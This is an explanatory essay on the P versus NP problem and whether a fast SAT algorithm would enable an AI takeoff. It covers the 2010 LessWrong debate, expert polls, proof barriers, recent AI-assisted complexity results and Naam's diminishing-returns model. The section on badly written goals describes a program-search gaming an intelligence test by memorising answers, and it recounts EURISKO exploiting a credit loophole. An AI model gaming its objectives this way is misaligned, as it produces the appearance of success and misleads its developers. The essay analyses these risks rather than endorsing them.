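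An alphabet of 50 symbols gives about 10¹⁷⁰ strings of length 100. Gödel noted that his machine would reduce the work from *N* steps to about log *N* or (log *N*)², which here means from 10¹⁷⁰ steps to a few hundred or a few hundred thousand. He thought this was entirely possible because some other calculations can be shortened by as much. He also asked how quickly a machine could tell whether a number is prime. In 2002 three computer scientists showed that this can be done in polynomial time, but his question about proofs remains open.

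Few people knew about the letter until 1988, when Gerhard Heise told the editors of Gödel's works that it was among von Neumann's papers. Urquhart (2014), in *Von Neumann, Gödel and Complexity Theory*, says it can be seen as the first formulation of the P versus NP question. The mathematician John Nash had come close to formulating the question a year before Gödel's letter, when he wrote to the US National Security Agency. Nash conjectured that for almost all sufficiently complex codes, the work of finding the key grows exponentially with the key's length.

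Aaronson points out that someone with a practical algorithm could collect all seven of the Clay Institute's million-dollar prizes, the first for P versus NP and the rest by having a computer search for proofs of the other six problems. This assumes that those proofs are at most about 10¹² symbols long, depending on the algorithm's speed. If Gödel's machine took exactly *n*² steps to find a proof of *n* symbols, then at a billion steps a second it would find a proof of three million symbols in under three hours and one of 10¹² symbols in about 32 million years. If it took exactly *n* steps, the longer proof would take about 17 minutes.

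In comments under his blog post *Introducing some British people to P vs. NP*, Aaronson says that some of the supposed effects of P = NP are speculative, but he calls faster proof-finding "completely obvious, straightforward, and uncontroversial". Finding proofs requires no assumptions about the outside world, because a proof checker defines exactly what counts as success. However, people might not understand why a theorem is true even after a machine finds a proof.

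### Breaking codes

A practical algorithm would also break most codes, including public-key cryptography, which lets a customer's computer and a shop's set up a shared secret without any earlier contact. Aaronson explains that finding the key is usually a search problem in NP, because an attacker can check mathematically whether a key is correct.

The usefulness of an algorithm for solving formulas with *n* variables would depend heavily on the power of *n* in its running time. For example, volunteers took eight months to factor RSA-129, a 129-digit number. Multiplying two 65-digit numbers by the school method takes about 46,000 single-bit products and then many additions, so a formula that encodes this multiplication and requires the product to equal RSA-129 would have roughly 300,000 variables. At a billion steps a second, an algorithm that took *n*² steps would find the two factors in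 a minute and a half. One that took *n*⁴ steps would need about 260,000 years, which is much slower than the volunteers' method.

The one-time pad would remain secure. It scrambles a message with a random key that is as long as the message and never used again. Five scrambled letters could mean APPLE under one key and TRAIN under another, so even a fast SAT algorithm couldn't tell which message was sent. Quantum key distribution would also remain secure, because it relies on physics. But the one-time pad needs huge keys that both sides share in advance, and quantum key distribution needs special hardware, so neither could quickly replace the codes that people use on the internet.

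### Finding compact programs

For AI, the most important consequence would be the ability to find small programs that do a given job. For example, one could ask whether any program of at most 1,000 bits gives the right answers to a list of examples, using at most 1,000 steps on each. This problem is in NP because you can check a proposed program by running it on the examples. A fast SAT algorithm would therefore find such a program if one existed. It would also find the shortest one if you repeated the search with lower length limits until no program was found.

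In Yudkowsky's parable about arithmetic, a creature has evolved to add numbers by looking them up in a table of 10,000 stored sums. The shortest program that reproduces the whole table would very probably use a general rule such as carrying, because a rule takes far less space than the table. A search for the shortest program would therefore find the kind of insight that evolution did not produce.

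A little arithmetic explains why short programs that fit the examples also tend to work on new cases. A program that is wrong in a fraction *e* of all cases passes *m* randomly chosen examples with probability (1 − *e*)^*m*. There are 2^*b* programs of *b* bits, so the chance that any of the bad ones passes is at most

2^*b* × (1 − *e*)^*m*.

With *b* = 1,000, *e* = 1% and *m* = 75,000, this is less than 10⁻²⁶. Any 1,000-bit program that fits all 75,000 examples is therefore almost certainly right more than 99% of the time, as long as new cases come from the same source as the examples.

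AI developers could use the same search to look for faster code for a training operation, a chip layout with fewer parts, or a learning method that reaches a given accuracy with less computation. They could also look for a better SAT algorithm. Yudkowsky admitted that nobody can apply calculus to itself to make it twice as powerful, but a SAT algorithm could help find its own replacement, so a single insight might start a cycle of improvement. The cycle could also end soon, as it did in Yudkowsky's example of a self-improving compiler. If no SAT algorithm can run in less than *n*² time, the search can only reduce the constant factor, which also has a limit.

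The size of the formulas would limit this feedback. The formula has to describe the program's run on every example, so 75,000 examples of 1,000 steps each need at least 75 million variables. At a billion steps a second, an *n*² algorithm would take 65 days to solve it, though using many processors might shorten that. Training methods are much harder to search for. The smallest training runs that Gundlach and colleagues used took about 10¹⁶ operations. With one variable for each operation, an *n*² algorithm would need 10³² steps, or about five million times the computation used to train GPT-4. An algorithm whose running time grew only in proportion to *n* could solve the formula easily. Unless the algorithm was that fast, it would improve AI first through components that are quick to test, or through mathematical theory about learning.

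### The 2010 debate on LessWrong

In 2010, LessWrong users argued about whether a fast algorithm for NP-complete problems would set off an AI takeoff, in the comments on rwallace's post *The Curve of Capability*. The post proposed as a general rule that each doubling of resources produces the same increase in ability. For example, each doubling of computing power adds roughly the same number of points to a chess program's rating. If the rule holds for AI, a self-improving system can't get far ahead of the rest of the world.

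JoshuaZ, who said complexity was close to his area of expertise, replied that better algorithms often help far more than faster computers. He thought a very fast takeoff would most likely happen because P = NP with a practical method, and said he would worry much less if P ≠ NP were proved. An earlier discussion had persuaded him, however, that P ≠ NP might be a smaller barrier to AI than he had thought.

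Paul Christiano answered that anyone who thought a takeoff was about as likely as P = NP already had little reason to worry. He thought a quadratic algorithm for SAT would probably let a clever human match the feared AI within a few weeks, so the danger would have little to do with AI. Christiano later became the leading defender of gradual takeoff, but at the time he thought an AI capable of a very fast takeoff could clearly exist on the computers of the day. He was uncertain about how likely people were to stumble on it.

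JoshuaZ disagreed about the clever human, writing that people evolved with little need to solve such problems and struggle even to multiply small numbers in their heads. Christiano explained that he meant someone with the algorithm could quickly gain power and then dominate society, not that people would rebuild their own brains. JoshuaZ replied that many of the best uses would work only while the owner kept the algorithm secret. That seems right for codebreaking, since people would stop trusting the broken codes once they knew about the algorithm. Secrecy matters less for proofs and designs, which keep their value after everyone knows how their owner found them.

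They also gave very different odds. JoshuaZ gave a 97% chance that P ≠ NP, 1% that P = NP and the standard axioms can prove it, and 2% that those axioms can't settle the question. Most of that 2% was for cases in which no fast algorithm exists anyway. Christiano said he would bet his life against a dollar that P ≠ NP, and put the chance that he was wrong at around one in a million.

Christiano then offered JoshuaZ a real bet. If mathematicians came to accept a proof that P ≠ NP, JoshuaZ would pay him $10,000 with a probability of one in a million, or one cent on average. If someone found an algorithm that provably solves 3SAT, a standard form of SAT, in at most about *n*⁴ steps, Christiano would pay $1 million. The bet breaks even if the chance of such an algorithm appearing is about one in 100 million. At one in a million, Christiano would be risking a dollar on average to win a cent. He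 liked the bet anyway, because he expected to stop caring about money if anyone found such an algorithm.

JoshuaZ wanted to change *n*⁴ to *n*⁷ because, he said, the best known methods for many problems in P are slower than *n*⁴. He also preferred to risk $1,000 at odds of one in 100,000, since he didn't have the larger sum. At a billion steps a second, a problem with 1,000 variables would take 17 minutes with *n*⁴ steps and about 32,000 years with *n*⁷. With *n*⁷, JoshuaZ could have won the bet with an algorithm too slow for most of the uses they were discussing. He reminded Christiano of the offer in another comment but apparently got no answer.

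Christiano came to agree that he had been overconfident. He had considered only how he could be wrong if his general understanding of mathematics was right. He now thought most of the risk came from the possibility that he and most other computer scientists were completely mistaken about the subject. He still considered this unlikely, but probably more likely than one in a million.

The largest concession came from rwallace, who wrote the original post. He had argued that a new algorithm usually speeds up only a small part of any larger job, but he accepted that a usable proof of P = NP would apply so widely that it would invalidate his argument against a takeoff. He thought an AI might still face other difficulties. He also suggested that the rule about doublings came partly from P ≠ NP. Doubling the computing power lets a search that tries every combination handle 101 variables instead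 of 100. With an *n*² algorithm, the same doubling would raise the limit from 100 to about 141, which would remove the usual reason for diminishing returns.

### Can a solver search for better programs?

Christiano thought he and JoshuaZ disagreed mainly about the step of using a SAT solver to find a compact program with some desired property, then using that program to get more out of the solver. JoshuaZ objected that general questions about what programs do, such as whether a given program will ever stop, are undecidable, which means that no algorithm can answer them correctly in every case.

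This is true, but developers rarely need a program that works for inputs of every size and may run forever. They usually need one that handles inputs up to a certain size and finishes within, say, a million steps, and questions with such limits are decidable. Gödel relied on the same distinction in his letter. No machine can decide, for every mathematical statement, whether it has a proof, but a machine can decide whether a statement has a proof of a given length.

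A developer may still want a program that works on every input up to the limit, not only on a list of examples. The question is then whether a program exists that gives the right answer for all inputs. SAT doesn't have this "for all" condition, but if P = NP, the solver can handle it in two stages. The first checks a proposed program against all inputs at once, and the second searches for a program that passes that check. With an *n*² algorithm, the two stages together take about *n*⁴ steps, so the search is possible but can require a very large amount of computation.

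### Games, opponents and goals

Another commenter, Liron, said that P versus NP had nothing to do with takeoff. He thought a practical algorithm for NP-complete problems would be nearly the same as being able to solve everything, and would make very fast takeoffs easy to produce. JoshuaZ replied that some natural problems would remain hard even with such an algorithm, such as deciding which player can force a win from a given Go position.

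A commenter called darius explained how Go differs from SAT. A Go player has a forced win if there is a move such that, for every reply, there is another move such that, for every reply to that, and so on until the game ends. In SAT, the question is only whether suitable values exist. Each added "for every" makes the search take more computation, and in Go their number grows with the length of the game. There is also no obvious short solution to check. If the opponent moves 100 times with ten sensible choices each time, a full winning plan has to cover 10¹⁰⁰ possible games.

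Christiano answered that people want to beat a particular opponent, not find out who would win with perfect play. If they can simulate that opponent, they can check a series of moves by playing it out, which puts the problem back in NP. He extended the point to any goal, since one could in principle simulate the world and see whether a plan succeeds, though he admitted that the computation would be impractical. His argument works well for beating a chess program, because anyone with a copy can simulate it exactly. But nobody has a simulation of a patient or an electorate accurate enough to check a plan for curing a disease or winning an election, and solving SAT faster wouldn't supply the measurements needed to build one.

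The solver also needs a goal that someone can write down. Aaronson stresses that P = NP would automate only creativity whose results a program can quickly check. To get symphonies as good as Mozart's, someone would first have to write a program that recognises them. The solver might help by finding a neural network that reproduces the judgements of hundreds of human experts, but nobody can say in advance how well it would judge new music.

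A badly written goal would be worse than none. Suppose a developer asks for the shortest program that passes an intelligence test of 100 yes-or-no questions. The solver will probably return little more than a list of the answers, which fits in 100 bits. EURISKO found a similar loophole when one of its rules was credited with other rules' discoveries, and a search through all possible programs would find any loophole shorter than the intended solution. A longer test would help, but by the formula for compact programs, guaranteeing 99% accuracy for a billion-bit program would take about 70 billion examples, and the solver's input formula would have to cover them all.

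## Could anyone find such an algorithm by trying?

If P ≠ NP, no polynomial-time algorithm for SAT exists, so no amount of cleverness or money will find one. Effort can't change whether an algorithm exists, but it can help with the other two conditions for a successful search, because researchers can look in a different place or build a better test of their ideas.

However, nobody has ruled the algorithm out. Complexity theorist Lance Fortnow notes in *Respect the P v NP Problem* (2026) that mathematicians can't even show that SAT has no algorithm that runs in quadratic time. All the evidence on whether the algorithm exists is therefore indirect, and some of it changed in October 2026.

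### Fifty years without an algorithm

Researchers have had good reason to look for a fast SAT algorithm since the early 1970s. Airlines, chip designers and intelligence agencies would value a practical one at far more than the Clay Institute's prize. The computer scientist Gerhard Woeginger kept a list of claimed solutions to the P versus NP problem, which had reached 116 by September 2016. Experts have accepted none of them. Lipton and Regan's *our thoughts on pnp* (2020) counts 62 that claimed P = NP and 49 that claimed P ≠ NP.

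This failure is stronger evidence against a practical algorithm than against P = NP. Suppose that in 1971 you had given an 80% chance to P ≠ NP, 10% to a practical algorithm, and 10% to an algorithm that needs something like *n*^1000 steps. Suppose also that fifty years of work had an 80% chance of finding the practical algorithm if it existed, but only a 5% chance of finding the impractical one. After finding neither, you should give the practical algorithm a chance of about 2%, while the impractical one stays at about 10%. These percentages are invented, but if a practical algorithm would have been easier to find, the failure to find either always makes it less likely relative to the impractical one.

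Failure to find such an algorithm is also weaker evidence that none exists if few people were really trying. Andrew Sutherland told Scientific American that experts and students may spend less time on a problem once it has a reputation for being hard. After an OpenAI model disproved a well-known conjecture, Harvard mathematician Melanie Matchett Wood suggested in Scientific American's *OpenAI announces AI’s biggest math breakthrough yet* that people had made little progress because they believed the conjecture was true. Most theorists likewise believe P ≠ NP, so few of them spend years looking for a fast SAT algorithm. But engineers and biologists run into NP-complete problems all the time, and they want faster methods whatever theorists believe.

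### What the polls measure

William Gasarch of the University of Maryland has polled researchers about P versus NP three times. The latest results appeared in Hemaspaandra's *SIGACT News Complexity Theory Column 100* in 2019. There seems to have been no poll since, as *Guess Which Way* (2024) still counts only three.

| Poll | Respondents | P ≠ NP | P = NP | Share for P ≠ NP among those who chose a side |
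|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2002 | 100 | 61 (61%) | 9 | 87% |
| 2012 | 152 | 126 (83%) | 12 | 91% |
| 2019 | 124 | 109 (88%) | 15 | 88% |

The share of respondents who expected P ≠ NP rose from 61% to 88% mainly because more people chose a side, which is why the last column hardly changes. In 2002, 22 of the 100 respondents said they didn't know. In 2019 Gasarch used an online form, and he suspects that people felt obliged to tick one of the answers it offered. Among respondents he judged to have thought hard about the problem, 99% expected P ≠ NP.

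Gasarch also asked believers in P ≠ NP to imagine three experts telling them that someone had settled the question, but not which way. Of the 89 people who answered, 17 said they would then guess P = NP. Gasarch would switch too. Switching is consistent with having believed P ≠ NP, because a single clever algorithm could prove P = NP tomorrow, whereas nobody seems close to a proof of P ≠ NP. Fortnow said his answer would depend on whether the three experts worked on complexity or on algorithms.

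### Aaronson's invisible fence

In *P ?= NP*, Scott Aaronson gives evidence against P = NP that doesn't depend on polling experts. He points out that researchers have found fast algorithms for thousands of problems and proved that thousands of others are NP-complete. If any problem had turned out to belong to both groups, P would equal NP. None has, although some problems in one group look nearly identical to problems in the other. For example, it is easy to decide whether a map can be coloured with two colours, but NP-complete to decide whether it can be coloured with three.

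The boundary is sharpest for approximate answers. Take a formula in which every condition involves three different variables. If you set each variable by tossing a coin, only one of the eight possible outcomes breaks a given condition, so on average you satisfy 7/8 of them, or 87.5%. In 1997 Johan Håstad proved that a fast algorithm guaranteed to satisfy 88%, even if it worked only on formulas that can be fully satisfied, would make P equal to NP. Known fast algorithms can guarantee 87.5% but no more. If P = NP, better fast algorithms exist, and it would be odd for the known ones to stop exactly at the threshold in Håstad's proof.

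Researchers can translate NP-complete problems into one another, so the thousands of problems are not independent tests, and one missing idea could explain every failure. Still, each problem gave different specialists a chance to find that idea by a different approach.

Fortnow compared believers in P = NP to people who think Elvis is still alive. He thinks AI and other advances have delivered most of the benefits people expected from P = NP without breaking encryption. If SAT were easy in practice, some codes would probably have been broken too.

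### Knuth's dissent

Donald Knuth, the author of *The Art of Computer Programming*, is the best-known dissenter. In a 2014 interview he said he had come to believe that P = NP, but didn't expect this to help anyone. He reasoned that if *M* is a finite but enormous number, a vast number of algorithms take *n*^*M* steps, and he found it hard to believe that they all fail. He expected a proof to show that an algorithm exists without revealing what it is.

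Mathematicians have proved theorems like that before. One by Neil Robertson and Paul Seymour guarantees a polynomial-time test for whether a network can be laid out in space without any knotted loops. The test checks the network for each pattern on a finite list of forbidden ones. The theorem doesn't provide the list, and nobody has completed it.

Knuth is right that P = NP could be true and have no practical use, but the number of candidate algorithms is weak evidence that one of them works. For example, there are infinitely many algorithms that sort names by comparing them, and none can do much better than merge sort in the worst case.

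### An algorithm we may already have

In 1973 Leonid Levin, who discovered NP-completeness independently of Cook, described a procedure that anyone can write down today. If P = NP, it solves every satisfiable formula in polynomial time. It has four steps:

1. List all possible programs, starting with the shortest.
2. Run them side by side on the formula. Give the first program half of the computer's steps, the second a quarter, the third an eighth, and so on.
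3. Whenever a program produces an answer, put the values into the formula and check them.
4. Stop when an answer passes.

Most of the programs are useless, but the check rejects their wrong answers. Suppose the tenth program on the list is a fast SAT algorithm. It gets one step in every 1,024, so the whole procedure takes about 1,024 times as long as that program would take alone, whatever the formula's length, plus the time for checking. If the tenth program runs in polynomial time, so does the whole procedure, even if nobody knows which program solves the formulas.

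A good program is unlikely to come as early as tenth. With a more careful division of time, the search takes about 2^*b* times as long as running a *b*-bit program alone. For a 1,000-bit program, which takes up about as much space as one English sentence, that factor is about 10³⁰¹. If the program needed *n*² steps, Levin's procedure would be faster than trying every combination only for formulas with more than about 1,020 variables. At that size, either method would take over 10²⁹⁰ years. On a formula with no solution, Levin's procedure never stops, because no answer passes the check.

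So if P = NP, people have had a polynomial-time algorithm for satisfiable formulas since 1973, but it has made no practical difference. They lack the insight, which here means knowing where on the list to look. Someone who knew all but 30 of the program's 1,000 bits would reduce the factor from 10³⁰¹ to about a billion, and each further bit would halve it.

In *NP-complete Problems and Physics*, Aaronson recalls Jack Edmonds, a pioneer of the field, arguing that for practical purposes P ≠ NP is "true today but might become false in the future". A mathematical statement can't become false over time, but the remark fairly describes what people know how to do.

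A capable researcher, or a system like AlphaEvolve, can search faster than Levin's procedure by trying promising programs first. If a language model assigned the right program a probability of one in a million, the search would take about a million tries instead of 10³⁰¹. But if P ≠ NP, the right program doesn't exist, so no search order will find it.

### Why a proof is so hard

A proof that P ≠ NP has to rule out every polynomial-time algorithm, including those that work for reasons nobody would guess. In an example Fortnow takes from Gasarch, an algorithm might look for a group of mutual friends in a network by calculating a list of numbers from the whole network (its eigenvalues) and comparing two at prime positions on the list. This doesn't work, but a proof still has to rule it out.

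A commenter under Fortnow's post replies that an infinite number of candidates needn't be an obstacle. For example, there is a short proof that no algorithm can decide, for every program, whether it will ever stop. The proof uses diagonalization, which constructs, for each candidate, a case on which it must fail. But diagonalization alone can't settle P versus NP, and neither can the main methods researchers tried next.

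The obstacle to diagonalization is relativization, which Theodore Baker, John Gill and Robert Solovay described in 1975. If every program could use a helper that instantly answers one type of question, arguments in which one program simply runs another would still work, whichever helper was used. But Baker, Gill and Solovay found one helper that makes P and NP equal and another that makes them different. The second helper can hold a secret *n*-bit password, for example, so that a program can check a guess with one question but may need 2^*n* guesses to find the password. An argument that works with every helper therefore can't settle whether P equals NP, because it would have to give the same answer with both of these helpers.

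Other researchers tried to show that SAT needs very large circuits by looking for a property that marks a function as complicated and then proving that SAT has it. In 1994 Alexander Razborov and Steven Rudich explained why most of these attempts, which they called natural proofs, can't succeed. The properties people used hold for most random functions, and a computer can test for them quickly if it has the function's full table of outputs. But good encryption uses small circuits to produce tables that look random. A test that reliably told complicated functions from simple ones would distinguish these tables from random ones, which would break the encryption. So if strong encryption exists, no natural proof can establish P ≠ NP.

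Around 1990 researchers got past relativization on some other questions by turning logic into arithmetic. With 1 for true and 0 for false, "*a* and *b*" becomes *a* × *b*, and "not *a*" becomes 1 − *a*. The arithmetic also works for values such as 7 that mean nothing in logic, so researchers can check a long calculation at a few random points. In 2008 Aaronson and Avi Wigderson showed that this method isn't enough to settle P versus NP. Even if the helpers also answer the arithmetic versions of their questions, some helpers make P and NP equal and others make them different. Aaronson and Wigderson called this barrier algebrization.

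These results rule out some methods of proving P ≠ NP, but they are not evidence that P = NP. We would expect decades of failure to prove P ≠ NP whether it is false, because no proof would exist, or true, because the barriers make a proof hard to find. The failure therefore does little to favour either answer.

A 2025 journal article claimed to prove that P ≠ NP and, more strongly, that SAT requires nearly 2^*n* steps. Allender and Williams (2025) replied in *Comment on "SAT Requires Exhaustive Search"* that the argument depends on an unjustified assumption about how all SAT algorithms must work.

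### What AI has added

AI's first contributions to complexity theory were small pieces of hardness proofs. In September 2025 Aaronson and Freek Witteveen released a paper on QMA, the quantum counterpart of NP, in which GPT-5 had supplied a key step. They needed to limit how close the largest of certain numbers λ could come to 1. GPT-5's first suggestion was wrong. Aaronson explained why, and after a few more rounds it proposed adding up 1/(1 − λ) over all the numbers, a sum that becomes huge when any of them approaches 1. Willison (2025) quotes Aaronson as saying that AI almost certainly couldn't yet write a whole paper of this kind, but could get an expert unstuck. The paper is about a quantum version of the free helpers, so its theorem concerns what certain methods can't do.

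In the same month, Ansh Nagda, Prabhakar Raghavan and Abhradeep Thakurta used AlphaEvolve on the problem of dividing a network into four groups so that as many links as possible run between groups. Earlier work had shown that guaranteeing more than 98.83% of the best possible number of links is NP-hard. AlphaEvolve found a better way of translating another hard problem into this one, which lowered the figure to 98.7%, slightly closer to what existing algorithms can guarantee.

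A year later the results were much larger. OpenAI's October 2026 release included a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which would settle where the boundary between tractable and NP-hard lies for a wide range of problems. The conjecture is that, given a set of simple equations of which 99% can hold at once, finding values that satisfy even 1% of them is NP-hard (Aaronson 2026, *Talk by Dana Moshkovitz*). Experts had been divided about whether it was true. In *On OpenAI and Quantum Parallel Repetition*, the quantum complexity theorist Henry Yuen writes that OpenAI sent him a proof that solved another open problem and began where his own 2016 work had stopped. About a month earlier, GPT-5.5 had made little progress on that problem.

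AI also helped find algorithms that experts had thought impossible. For half a century, researchers conjectured that checking whether any three numbers in a list add up to zero takes essentially *n*² steps. Virginia Williams and Josh Alman, using a crucial idea from an Anthropic model, showed that *n*^1.9992 steps are enough. For a million numbers, this would save only about 1% of the steps, even if the new method had no extra overhead.

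The most important of these results concerns SAT itself. In 1999 Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi proposed the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which holds that each additional variable in a 3SAT formula multiplies the work by at least some fixed factor above 1, however good the algorithm. Hundreds of papers rely on it. On 26 October OpenAI announced that the hypothesis is false, and Anthropic released its own proof within hours. According to Fortnow and Gasarch (2026), in *The Exponential Time Refutation*, OpenAI's algorithm takes roughly

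2^(*c* × *n* × log log *n* / √(log *n*))

steps for some constant *c*. As *n* grows, log log *n* / √(log *n*) slowly shrinks towards zero, so the cost of each additional variable shrinks too.

The exponent shrinks extremely slowly relative to *n*. If *c* is 1 and the logarithms are to base 2, the algorithm is no faster on a formula with 65,536 variables than trying every combination. The exponent doesn't fall to *n*/2 until the formula has 2²⁵⁶ variables, or about 10⁷⁷. According to Tamindir's *Yapay Zekanın 27 Yıllık Bilgisayar Bilimi Hipotezini Çürüttüğü İddia Edildi* (2026), Anthropic's paper states that the result has no bearing on solving formulas in practice.

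Enter.co's *OpenAI dice que su IA refutó la Hipótesis del Tiempo Exponencial* reports that Impagliazzo, Paturi and Ryan Williams of MIT agreed to examine OpenAI's proof but wrote that nobody should treat their involvement as certification. Lean has checked a slightly weaker version, and two computer scientists have posted simpler proofs. Fortnow hadn't verified the argument but considered it safe to assume that the hypothesis was false.

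### Does this make P = NP more likely?

*Things We Did Not Know How to Compute* (Lipton and Regan, 2023) asked whether a surprising algorithm from an AI should count as evidence for P = NP. The SAT result should count as some evidence. Most experts believed that no such algorithm existed, for much the same reasons that they believe P ≠ NP, which is also a claim about SAT. They were wrong. Both companies say their models found the algorithm on 16 October, which suggests that it wasn't especially hard for models of that strength to find. Williams, a long-time sceptic of the hypothesis, felt vindicated, according to The News International's *AI models challenge one of Computer Science’s biggest assumptions*.

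But P ≠ NP is a much weaker claim than the refuted hypothesis. It requires only that the work grow faster than every polynomial, and the new algorithm's work still does. The Unique Games proof is evidence for P ≠ NP, since it adds to the list of places where a fast algorithm would have to cross the fence. I don't expect the two results together to change many of Gasarch's respondents' answers, though they should make the 99% less sure.

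No AI company has announced an answer to P versus NP. Aaronson noticed that a proof of P ≠ NP was missing from OpenAI's October results, "surely not for lack of trying". In late November Axios' *AI’s assault on the impossible* (2026) reported that OpenAI and Anthropic had published competing proofs about a "mathematical cousin" of the problem. Judging from The News International's *AI and P vs NP problem* (2026), this seems to be a question about algebraic formulas that Leslie Valiant posed in the 1970s. Answering it would not settle P versus NP. Axios also quoted Aaronson as "virtually certain" that AI companies were holding back major results in cryptography. Even if he is right, breaking a code wouldn't show that P = NP. Many codes depend on factoring, for example, which nobody has shown to be NP-complete.

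In June, Fortnow wrote that he didn't expect people or machines to settle P versus NP in his lifetime. He also complained that he couldn't get an AI to produce a complete Lean proof of even a trivial fact about P. Four months later, models were producing Lean proofs of some of the hardest results in his field. His forecast could still be right, but part of his reason for it no longer holds.

### What brains prove

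A search for a fast SAT algorithm might fail because no such algorithm exists. The search for better AI methods is less likely to fail for that reason, because human brains already learn efficiently. A brain runs on about 20 watts and learns a language from far less text than a language model needs. Unless brains do something that no computer can imitate, an efficient learning method exists for computers too.

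| Goal | Does a method exist? | Is there a known limit? |
|---|---|---|
| Sort a million names by comparing them | Yes, with about 19 million comparisons | At least 18.5 million |
| Solve SAT in polynomial time | Unknown | Nobody has excluded even *n*² |
| Learn as efficiently as a person | Yes, the brain does | Not a close one |
| Learn far more efficiently than a person | Unknown | Not a close one |

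A fast takeoff that depends on new insights requires what the last row describes, and brains are much weaker evidence for that. The brain had to fit through the birth canal, run on the food a forager could gather, and be built from cells that fire at most a few hundred times a second. An engineer can escape all these constraints with better hardware, without any new insight into how learning works. The constraints therefore don't show whether evolution's method itself leaves room for a large improvement.

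Counting possible outcomes sets one limit on learning, as it does on sorting. If a rule could be any of 2^1000 equally likely possibilities, no learner can be sure of identifying it from fewer than 1,000 yes-or-no observations. But in ordinary life some rules are much more likely than others, and nobody knows how far people are from making the best possible use of their observations.

In narrower fields, machines have already shown that better methods than ours exist. A chess program on a phone beats the world champion using less power than a brain, so the human way of playing chess was never close to the best possible. This evidence covers only chess, and the existence of a better method has to be shown separately for each other field.

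## If P does not equal NP, is a takeoff ruled out?

P ≠ NP would not rule out a takeoff. It would mean that no polynomial-time algorithm solves every case of SAT, but an AI would not need one to become far more capable than people. Some sceptics argue more broadly that the difficulty of designing better minds rises so quickly that a self-improving AI would soon stall.

### Naam's calculation

In his early 2014 essay *The Singularity is Further Than it Appears*, the science fiction writer Ramez Naam compared designing a mind to simulating molecules. Computing power per dollar had grown by a factor of trillions since chemists began using computers in the 1950s, but exact calculations were still out of reach for anything with more than a few electrons. Chemists therefore use approximations, and even with the fastest of these, the computation needed grows with the square of the system's size.

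Suppose, by analogy, that designing a mind of intelligence *N* takes *N*² units of work. On that assumption, Naam originally concluded that an AI twice as intelligent as the team that built it could design a successor only 70% as intelligent as itself. The essayist Gwern objects in *Complexity no Bar to AI* that the AI could copy itself to get a successor 100% as intelligent. An online commenter, ChickenOfDoom, asked why an AI smarter than its makers couldn't at least match their results. Another commenter replied that Naam had divided by the square root of 2 when he should have multiplied by it.

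In the updated version of the post, the AI builds a successor 40% more intelligent than itself, the next one gains another 19%, and the gains keep shrinking as the total approaches a doubling. In this model, the work needed to build an AI is the square of its intelligence. A team of intelligence 1 does 4 units of work in a year, enough to build an AI of intelligence 2. That AI works twice as fast, so it does 8 units in a year and builds a successor of intelligence √8, or 2.83. The successor does 11.3 units in a year and builds an AI of intelligence 3.36. An AI of intelligence 4 would do 16 units in a year, just enough to build another AI of intelligence 4, so progress stops there.

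### What the calculation holds fixed

This ceiling exists only because each AI has one year and starts from nothing. If each AI built on its predecessor's work, the units would accumulate and intelligence would keep rising. The table shows the result of each version after ten years, still assuming that the first AI has intelligence 2 and took the team a year to build.

| Work to reach intelligence *N* | Each AI starts again | Each AI builds on the last |
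|---|---|---|
| Proportional to *N*² | 4.0 | 20 |
| Proportional to *N*^1.5 | 7.8 | 84 |
| Proportional to *N* | 2,048 | 118,098 |

Naam is right that *N*² gives no runaway on fixed hardware. Even when the work accumulates, intelligence rises by about the same amount each year, so each doubling takes longer than the last. But the outcome depends strongly on the exponent, and Naam takes his from chemistry, where *N* is the size of the system. He uses *N* for the ability to do AI research, and no theorem connects that to system size.

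The accumulating version is equivalent to the model with returns to research *r*, in which reaching efficiency *N* takes *N*^(1/*r*) work. Naam's exponent of 2 corresponds to an *r* of 0.5. Estimates of *r* from the records of language models range from about 0.6 to 1.4, which correspond to exponents from 1.7 down to 0.7. This range includes both slowing and accelerating progress. Hertling (2014), in *The singularity is still closer than it appears*, compares the question to Drake's equation for the number of alien civilisations, because the answer depends on several quantities that nobody knows precisely.

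Naam also gives the example of Intel, which uses its own chips to design better ones without setting off a takeoff. The time between doublings has stayed roughly constant. But steady doubling is exponential growth, whereas the *N*² calculation predicts a plateau. The chip industry kept up the pace partly by hiring far more researchers, which the calculation leaves out.

The result also depends on the assumption that each AI works for one year. An AI of intelligence 4 that worked for two years would do 32 units of work and build a successor of intelligence 5.7. On the other hand, a minimum time per generation would limit even a very strong feedback loop. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), the philosopher Toby Ord shows that growth can't approach infinity at a finite date unless the time per generation falls rapidly towards zero. A three-month training run for every new AI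 would prevent such growth, but a tenfold gain per generation would still make AI 10,000 times as capable within a year.

### Worst cases and typical cases

Gwern lays out the general argument from hardness as a chain of premises and considers each of the first five questionable or false. The argument is that most useful tasks belong to hard classes such as NP-hard (at least as hard as every problem in NP), and that computers can solve only small instances of hard problems. The best agent would therefore solve problems only slightly larger than its rivals can, for slightly greater rewards that make little difference in the long run. Even all AIs together would then change little.

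The first premise rests on confusing a class of problems with the particular problems people need to solve. If a problem is NP-hard and P ≠ NP, no polynomial-time method can find the best answer in every case. But most people can accept an answer slightly worse than the best, or a method that occasionally fails.

The travelling salesman problem is to find the shortest route that visits every city on a list and returns to the start. With 85,900 cities, the number of possible routes has more than 386,000 digits, yet Gwern reports that researchers have found the shortest. For a list of 1,904,711 cities around the world, by 2007 they had a route within 0.0474% of the shortest possible, which is an error of less than half a kilometre per 1,000 kilometres.

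SAT can be just as manageable. Gwern quotes a 2012 paper by Jussi Rintanen, whose program turns planning problems into logical formulas. The program solved one formula with nearly 20 million variables in 14.5 seconds, without ever having to undo a choice. Random formulas can be much harder. If every condition involves three variables and there are about 4.3 conditions per variable, a solver may need days to prove that a formula with several hundred variables has no solution. Formulas from planning have regularities that a solver can use.

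Approximation doesn't always help, though. By Håstad's theorem, guaranteeing to satisfy 88% of a formula's conditions can be as hard as solving SAT. The travelling salesman problem is easier to approximate when the distances come from a map, because they are consistent with one another. If the distances could be any numbers, guaranteeing a route at most a thousand times as long as the shortest one would be NP-hard.

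Training AI is an example. In 1988 Avrim Blum and Ronald Rivest proved that it is NP-complete to decide whether a neural network of only three nodes can classify a given set of examples perfectly. Developers now train networks with billions of adjustable numbers. They never find the best possible settings, but the networks can be useful without them.

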